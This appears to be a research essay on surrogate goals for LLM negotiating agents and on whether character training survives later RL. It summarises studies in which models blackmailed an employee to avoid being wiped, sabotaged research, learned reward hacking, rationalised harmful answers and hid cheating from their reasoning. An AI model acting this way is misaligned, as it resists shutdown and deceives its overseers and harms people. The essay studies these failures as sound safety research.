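The maze agents kept an early goal when keeping it did not reduce their reward, but conflict aversion often does reduce reward. A surrogate goal instead limits the harm from conflict by giving rivals something harmless to threaten. The agent remains as willing to refuse demands as before, so later training might be less likely to remove the surrogate goal.

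### Redirecting a threat

The Center on Long-Term Risk traces the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which describes a woman, Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her own preferences so that she also cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out that threat, nobody dies.

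In the contract dispute, B's agent threatens to sue unless A accepts $400. Suing would cost B $200, because B would end up with $200 instead of the $400 it would keep by giving way. Suppose A's agent responds to "accept $400 or we will burn $200 of our own money" exactly as it responds to the threat of a lawsuit. Both threats then cost B the same to carry out and work equally often, so B's agent loses nothing by switching to the one that is harmless to A. If A's agent refuses and B burns the money, A still gets the $600 it asked for, instead of the $200 it would have had after a lawsuit.

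Baumann describes surrogate goals as a change in what an agent cares about, but a narrower version doesn't require a new value. In concession equivalence, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes, the agent is just as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an equally credible real one. Researchers have tried to build this decision procedure into language models.

### Training a model to treat two threats alike

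For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected most of them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the paired version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

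The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all well behind today's. Some of them never gave in to any threat in early trials, which would have made the two responses match trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a standard prompt that told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore any threat that did not harm the user. They then compared several ways of adding the surrogate goal:

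- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat money-burning threats like real ones.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to both threats in the same way.
- A three-step method asked a model whether the text contained a money-burning threat, had it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and then asked for a decision on the rewritten text. In a variant, a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

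Each step of the three-step method runs in a separate conversation. The conversation in which the model makes the decision does not include the original threat, so the model cannot refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

For fine-tuning, let *p* be the original model's probability of giving in to the real threat in a scenario, and *q* the trained model's probability of giving in to the paired money-burning threat. The ideal loss measures the distance between them, for instance

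(*q* − *p*)²,

averaged over scenarios. A model that gives in to a real threat 20% of the time should also give in to the harmless one 20% of the time. A second term can penalize any change in how the model responds to real threats.

The researchers could not minimize this loss directly, so they trained on sampled responses. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only example responses, and a model that reasons before answering can reach the same decision through too many chains of thought to sum their probabilities. If the original model gave in to a real threat in two out of ten responses, the training data paired the money-burning threat with two responses that gave in and eight that refused. The data also included real threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged, and refusals of pointless threats. The researchers trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.

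In two of the three main fine-tuning variants, the example responses never mentioned surrogate goals. The model learned to answer one kind of threat with reasoning written for another, even though its prompt still said to ignore harmless threats. Examples written by GPT-3.5 itself worked better than examples written by the stronger GPT-4.

### Results and side effects

The researchers sampled 20 decisions per scenario and estimated the squared difference between *q* and *p*, correcting for sampling noise. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

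A surrogate goal should have no effect when nobody is making a threat. An agent that hated burning money in general might waste resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat.

| Method | Match between the two responses | Typical change when there is no threat | Effect on capability tests |
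|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Poor | Just over 5 points with reasoning, over 10 without | Varies, with a large drop for Claude 3 Opus |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Nearly as good | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

The changes are in percentage points and include shifts in either direction, so they do not show that the fine-tuned models had come to dislike burning money. Those models also received the surrogate-goal prompt in this test, which may explain part of the change. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed responses to real threats, while the single prompt changed them noticeably.

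Oesterheld and colleagues showed that developers can install the procedure fairly precisely. They did not train the models any further after adding the surrogate goal, so the study provides no evidence about how long the procedure lasts. The models also did not face an opponent that could choose which threat to make.

### Why competition might leave it alone

The argument that surrogate goals would survive later competitive training depends on bargaining power. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for players who bargain through representatives. Surrogate goals are one example. In another, two agents bargain as they would have anyway but agree to accept the result of a simulated war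 if talks fail.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, such changes can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power, because each side keeps making the same demands. An ordinary conflict-averse agent gives up some bargaining power, while an agent that commits never to give in takes power from the other side, which may then punish it for the commitment. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that makes threats neither more nor less attractive, partly to avoid such punishment. If a surrogate goal leaves neither side worse off, rivals have no reason to punish the agent for having it, and the agent has no reason to drop it. The agenda does not discuss whether surrogate goals survive RL, so extending its argument to later training is an inference.

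Perfect neutrality is hard to achieve because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), a threatener may know better than the target what it would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann models this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), where these losses include damage to the threatener's reputation. The simplest remedy is to make the harmless threat more attractive, which gives up some bargaining power. For example, A's agent could give in to lawsuit threats 50% of the time and to threats to burn money 55% of the time. B's agent would then earn $14 more per negotiation by threatening to burn money. A would earn $10 less than if both figures were 50%, and competition could select against agents that accept this loss.

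Agents may also demand more when they expect conflict to be less harmful. The agenda compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. An agent that would demand 50% of a disputed resource from a rival that used real threats might demand 60% if it expected conflict to be harmless. The agenda also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before any other bargaining commitments. If so, a developer would have to instil the surrogate goal before competitive training, which would expose the goal to that training.

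Agents also may not protect a surrogate goal as they would protect other values. Baumann notes that a surrogate goal attracts threats, so the agent may want to remove it or shield it with a further surrogate goal. To prevent this, Baumann suggests making the agent also care about keeping its new values.

### Fixed and adaptive opponents

Nobody appears to have run RL on an agent with a surrogate goal. We can make a prediction from the contract dispute, but it would rest on a simple example rather than an experiment.

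Suppose the reward is the money A actually receives, and A's agent starts out giving in to either threat half the time. When A's agent refuses, B's agent backs down 60% of the time and otherwise carries out the threat. Refusing a lawsuit threat earns A $440 on average, as before. Refusing a burning threat earns A $600 every time, because only B's money burns. Giving in to either threat earns A $400.

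Refusing therefore gains A $40 against a lawsuit threat and $200 against a burning threat. If B's agent is fixed and always threatens to burn money, removing the surrogate goal through RL would increase reward five times as much as teaching A's agent to refuse lawsuit threats would. A's agent would learn, correctly, that burning threats are harmless.

The prediction changes if B's agent goes back to threatening lawsuits once burning threats stop working. The table shows A's average earnings per negotiation, assuming A's response to lawsuit threats stays the same.

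| | B's agent always threatens to burn money | B's agent uses whichever threat works better |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent keeps the surrogate goal | $500 | $500 |
| A's agent ignores burning threats | $600 | $420 |

The $500 in the right-hand column assumes that B's agent chooses the burning threat when both threats work equally well. Against an adaptive opponent, losing the surrogate goal costs A $80 per negotiation, so reward could in principle sustain the goal.

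Ordinary RL might still fail to account for that cost. In any one negotiation, refusing a burning threat earns $200 more than giving in, so training reinforces the refusal. If B's agent returns to lawsuits only in later rounds of training, the algorithm doesn't attribute the loss to the earlier refusals that caused it. Once burning threats disappear, A's agent also no longer encounters the situations that could restore its old response.

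The cost would affect training if each episode were a series of disputes between the same two agents, and B's agent went back to lawsuits after A's agent ignored a few burning threats. Advantage Alignment, which taught language models to reciprocate, might also help.

Even then, reward would preserve only part of the procedure. B's agent keeps using burning threats as long as they work at least as often as lawsuits, so A's agent could earn more by giving in less often to both. It would earn nearly $600 if it almost never gave in to either, but did so slightly more often for burning threats. Training could therefore keep the redirection of threats while removing the agent's willingness to settle. That would be dangerous if the agent later met an opponent that made only real threats.

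At the other extreme, an agent so conflict-averse that it always settles earns $400 whichever threat it faces. Since no threat against it is carried out, it gains nothing by redirecting threats, and training doesn't reward keeping the surrogate goal. In this example, the benefit of a surrogate goal is proportional to how often the agent refuses.

A developer could remove the pressure by changing the reward. If A's agent lost $400 of reward whenever B burned its money, just as A's agent does after a lawsuit, refusing would earn $440 against either threat, and training would not push the agent to treat the two threats differently. But whoever runs the later training would have to know about the surrogate goal and want to keep it.

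### In the weights or in surrounding software

Later training changes the model's weights, where fine-tuning stores the procedure. It does not directly alter the prompts, or the code that runs them, where the three-step method stores it. Suppose competitive training makes A's agent hold out more often against lawsuit threats. The software still turns each burning threat into a lawsuit threat before the model decides, so the agent also holds out more often against burning threats. Its responses to the two kinds of threat still match, but it has become less restrained.

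This protection also depends on the model that recognises and rewrites the threats. If the same model also responds to them, later training could make it worse at recognising and rewriting threats, or more likely to refuse to do so, as GPT-3.5 often did. A developer could assign those two tasks to a separate model and exclude it from the later training.

Running the software during competitive training could teach the model that lawsuits do no harm. The model would receive what looked like a lawsuit threat, refuse it and get $600 every time, because B had only burned its own money. It might then provoke a real lawsuit. A model with the surrogate goal in its weights can distinguish the two threats, so it could learn to ignore only the harmless one. The developer could avoid the problem by switching the software off during training or by charging the model for burned money as if it were a lawsuit.

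Software that rewrites threats may be more convincing to rivals. Baumann observes that people infer what an agent cares about from what it does, and an agent that spends nothing on its surrogate goal gives them little evidence that it cares about that goal. If B's agent doubts that a threat to burn money will work, it will threaten to sue instead. A's developer could let B inspect the code that rewrites threats, but B would also need to trust that A was running it.

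Rewriting becomes harder outside simple scenarios like those in the study, where the models could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the target of a threatened smear campaign might instead run advertisements in its own defence, and there is no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

Software is also easy to remove. If rivals kept making burning threats anyway, A would earn more by deleting the code, so the company would face the same incentive that RL would otherwise have applied to the model.

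## Teaching reasons and character instead of correct responses

A surrogate goal changes how an agent responds to one kind of threat. Developers can also try to teach a model a whole character and the reasons for behaving well, in the hope that it will behave well in situations the training examples didn't cover. Several groups tested in 2026 whether this kind of teaching generalises better than examples of correct behaviour, but fewer tested whether its effects last longer.

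### Tests that tempt a model to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, changed how it trains its models after they behaved badly in tests built around fictional dilemmas, which researchers call honeypots. In the best-known one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can then threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. Two other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

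Unlike the negotiation experiments, the blackmail test measures willingness to threaten, but a model can decline to blackmail for reasons that have little to do with conflict. In one response after retraining, Claude called blackmail coercive and unethical, but it also accepted being wiped because the company had the right to order it. This response could reflect deference to the company rather than an aversion to ruinous fights.

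### Resisting temptation with and without reasons

The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the roughly 10,000 transcripts in which Claude resisted the temptation. This reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. Claude resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but discussed its ethical obligations more often. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%.

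In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. One user, who protected a power grid from cyberattacks, asked how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Claude set out the trade-offs but left the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
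| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final revision | About 3 million | 19% |

In the final revision, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the advice hardly helped, so the change from acting to advising cannot explain the improvement. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons either, because the extra instructions and the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways.

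The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on temptations similar to the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on that kind of assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a developer who trained and tested A's agent on lawsuits could mistake a narrow rule for a general aversion to conflict.

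### What a stated reason adds

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the effect of reasons on a much simpler behaviour. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%.

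But an irrelevant sentence also helped. When the responses began with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", the model boxed 62.5% of its answers to the other questions. De la Fuente and Conmy could not explain this. Other filler sentences helped less, and none helped as much as the stated reason. Part of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore not depend on their content.

They also trained models to give weight to animal suffering. Models trained on responses that explained this concern showed more of it in new situations than a model trained on responses that made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. These models did not bring up animals when asked for help with code. A conflict-averse agent would need to be similarly selective, worrying about ruinous fights without treating every disagreement as one.

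### Documents and stories about good character

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude's character with documents Claude wrote. Some resembled blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then on ordinary chat transcripts. With a large, carefully made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

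The documents did not target blackmail. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and the narration described how the AI character reached its decisions. The characters set healthy boundaries and stayed calm under pressure, as a firm but conflict-averse negotiator would have to. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether these psychological skills mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

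Models that could answer more factual questions about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But models answered differently when asked "What does Claude think?" than when asked "What do you think?" Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, so a model can apparently learn what a character values without fully adopting those values.

### RL that rewarded harmlessness

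To find out whether these improvements last, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small Claude model through RL:

- a baseline fine-tuned on general chat and agent data, mostly harmless uses such as maths and coding
- a version trained on the constitution documents and then on the same general data
- a version trained on the documents and then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
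- a version trained on the documents and then on answers about its values and beliefs

The gains from the documents and the high-quality examples survived the RL. Kutasov and colleagues report that the earlier training and the RL worked well together and produced a better final model.

However, the RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed every version towards the character that the documents described, and even the baseline improved. The experiment shows that the baseline did not catch up, but not that the character would survive RL that rewarded abandoning it. The equivalent for A's agent would be to teach it why lawsuits are wasteful and then train it on disputes in which settling earned the most.

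Kutasov and colleagues describe the same limit. They do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) in environments that encourage it. They say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Rewarding good traits directly

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* used rewards, whereas Kutasov and colleagues had mainly used explanations. The researchers generated conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious downsides, and rewarded responses that showed those traits. These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data. A comparison model received the same amount of RL on standard data alone.

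The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of its training, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three declines were statistically significant.

Training in one area also improved behaviour in others. A model whose extra conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations of other behaviour, such as deception and cheating on code. In another run, the researchers kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, so the gains came from rewarding the traits. These results also show that a model can generalise broadly without training on explanations of why good behaviour matters.

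Part of the change was greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, although it did better on questions that neither model refused. Similar caution could make a negotiator walk away more often, which is not the same as avoiding damaging conflict.

### A comparison model with no RL

The researchers then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

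| Evaluation | Model with no RL | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Outside medicine, the trait-trained model lost much less than the other model, but it lost nearly as much on HealthBench, which measures the behaviour that the fine-tuning targeted. This looks more like a reduction in the range of situations where the trait applies than a general weakening of it.

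But the two models in the fine-tuning test differed in how much RL they had received, as well as in their training on traits. The comparison model had received no RL, as OpenAI's summary of the work also states, whereas both models in the earlier comparison had received the same amount. A long run of ordinary RL might have made the model's behaviour just as hard to change, which the researchers acknowledge. A fair test would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to a model that had received only standard RL.

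A separate test, which used prompts, did include a comparison model with the same amount of RL. When the prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Both improved by similar amounts when the prompt asked for careful advice. This is better evidence that the trait training itself made the model harder to steer towards harmful behaviour, but a prompt, unlike later training, does not change a model's parameters.

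### How much of early training remains

Character can also come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on text that differed only in its content about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well, often after considering a harmful alternative.

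The researchers tested the models with short scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. The extra documents covered situations similar to those in the test, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

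Both models then went through the same fine-tuning for chat and safety. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model still chose it 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, about 70% of its original size, because the ordinary model improved.

This later training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It included no RL, and its safety examples did not reward the misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues also found that the early documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

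OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model similar to o4-mini, which then went through RL on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best on the multiple-choice scenarios, but by a smaller margin. In tests where the models acted as agents, the documents made no clear difference on average. This RL did not reward misbehaviour as such, so an early influence can evidently be too weak to matter even when later training does not work against it.

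On most of the chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI helped about as much as documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both may have made alignment more prominent to the model. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, even the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one. If so, the documents may have taught the models to recognise a topic more than to care about an outcome.

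Training on documents about a trait did help it last in one of de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments. They took two versions of a Qwen model from Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining*. Both had learned a philosophy of impermanence meant to reduce self-interested misconduct, but only one had first been trained on documents about it. Both versions were then trained further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement, while the version with them had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run.

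### When later training favours the opposite

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of contrary training can be enough. Its models assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world. Before learning the task, one model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter for sharing out work fairly. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both following the charter and minimising cost.

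When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter. The retrained model followed the charter 13% of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The 2% of examples had so much influence partly because the others fit both motives. Competitive training could have the same imbalance. In most contract talks, an agent that dislikes lawsuits and an agent that wants only money may both settle. A few disputes in which holding out paid more could then decide which motive the agent learned. Including examples on both sides did not fully solve the problem. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, each model's taught motive still weakened.

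That experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but Baines and colleagues also tried RL on tasks where both motives led to the same choice. Without visible reasoning, the charter documents made only an 8% difference, compared with 34% after supervised fine-tuning. With visible reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Khursheed and colleagues ran the most direct test of instilled character against opposing RL. Their models learned to break a constitution's rules but kept some of its character elsewhere. The models had first learned the constitution thoroughly, through documents, example answers and RL that rewarded following it. When later RL rewarded harmful answers disguised as maths problems, they learned to argue that their rules did not apply. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Such arguments came before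 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL.

Conflict aversion could fail in this way while still seeming intact. If a developer asked about its values, A's agent might still say that it wants to avoid ruinous fights, but decide that a lawsuit is only a formal step in a negotiation.

Rewarding the models for following the constitution on other prompts during the same RL slowed the change, but by the end they still gave harmful answers to 65% of the disguised requests. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore their earlier refusals. The initial resistance may not have come from the rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted for about as long.

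Khursheed and colleagues also describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward, who used RL to reward cheating in models with different attitudes to it. When models with an anti-cheating character learned to cheat, they produced more of these self-serving arguments and more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the models' character survived later RL in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment because the RL did not reward the opposite behaviour.

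Their finding that reasons made little difference is weaker evidence against teaching values. The constitution with reasons based its other rules on loyalty to America. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world's trust, which is a reason to protect America's reputation rather than to care about the people harmed. The model may also never have closely connected the rules to that loyalty, since the loyalty often faded while the rules held up about as well as rules given without reasons.

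### A value or a broader heuristic

Training Claude to give advice also made it behave better when it had to act for itself, as we would expect if it had learned a value. But it could also have learned a broad decision procedure, such as listing its options whenever a prompt looked like an ethical dilemma and rejecting any that broke a rule. Claude would pass all three honeypot tests by following that procedure. The procedure might do nothing in an ordinary price negotiation that was slowly becoming a ruinous fight, because the prompt would not look like a dilemma.

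Before the retraining, Claude's behaviour depended on one superficial cue, the name the scenario gave the AI. Claude Sonnet 4 was significantly more likely to sabotage research when that name was not Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model was less attached to the character it had learned in safety training when it had another name. Company A might well give its negotiating agent a different name, and a developer would want to know whether the agent was still restrained under that name.

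A value should also respond to how much is at stake. Baines and colleagues came closest to testing this by varying how much more the charter's choice of crew cost than the cheapest one. The model trained only on ambiguous examples followed the charter about equally often as the extra cost rose, which looks more like a rule than a value with a modest weight. After training on the 2% of profit-favouring examples, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. The charter is a list of rules that never mentions cost, so a model taught to dislike conflict for the losses it causes might behave differently.

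A genuine value that generalised well would not necessarily last longer than a narrow rule. Suppose one version of A's agent has learned only to settle lawsuits, while another understands why ruinous fights are bad and also avoids price wars. If later RL includes price wars in which fighting earns reward, but no lawsuits, it does not directly penalise the first agent's rule. The second agent loses reward each time it avoids a price war, so training could weaken the value that also leads it to settle lawsuits.

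The Hawk–Dove analysis favours teaching the value when both agents recognise the conflict, because an agent that understands why fighting is harmful can still be firm when a fight is unlikely. The balance between these effects depends on which disputes the later training contains. To measure it, a developer could use examples to teach one agent to settle and explanations to teach another, adjust the training until both settled equally often, and then put both through the same competitive RL.
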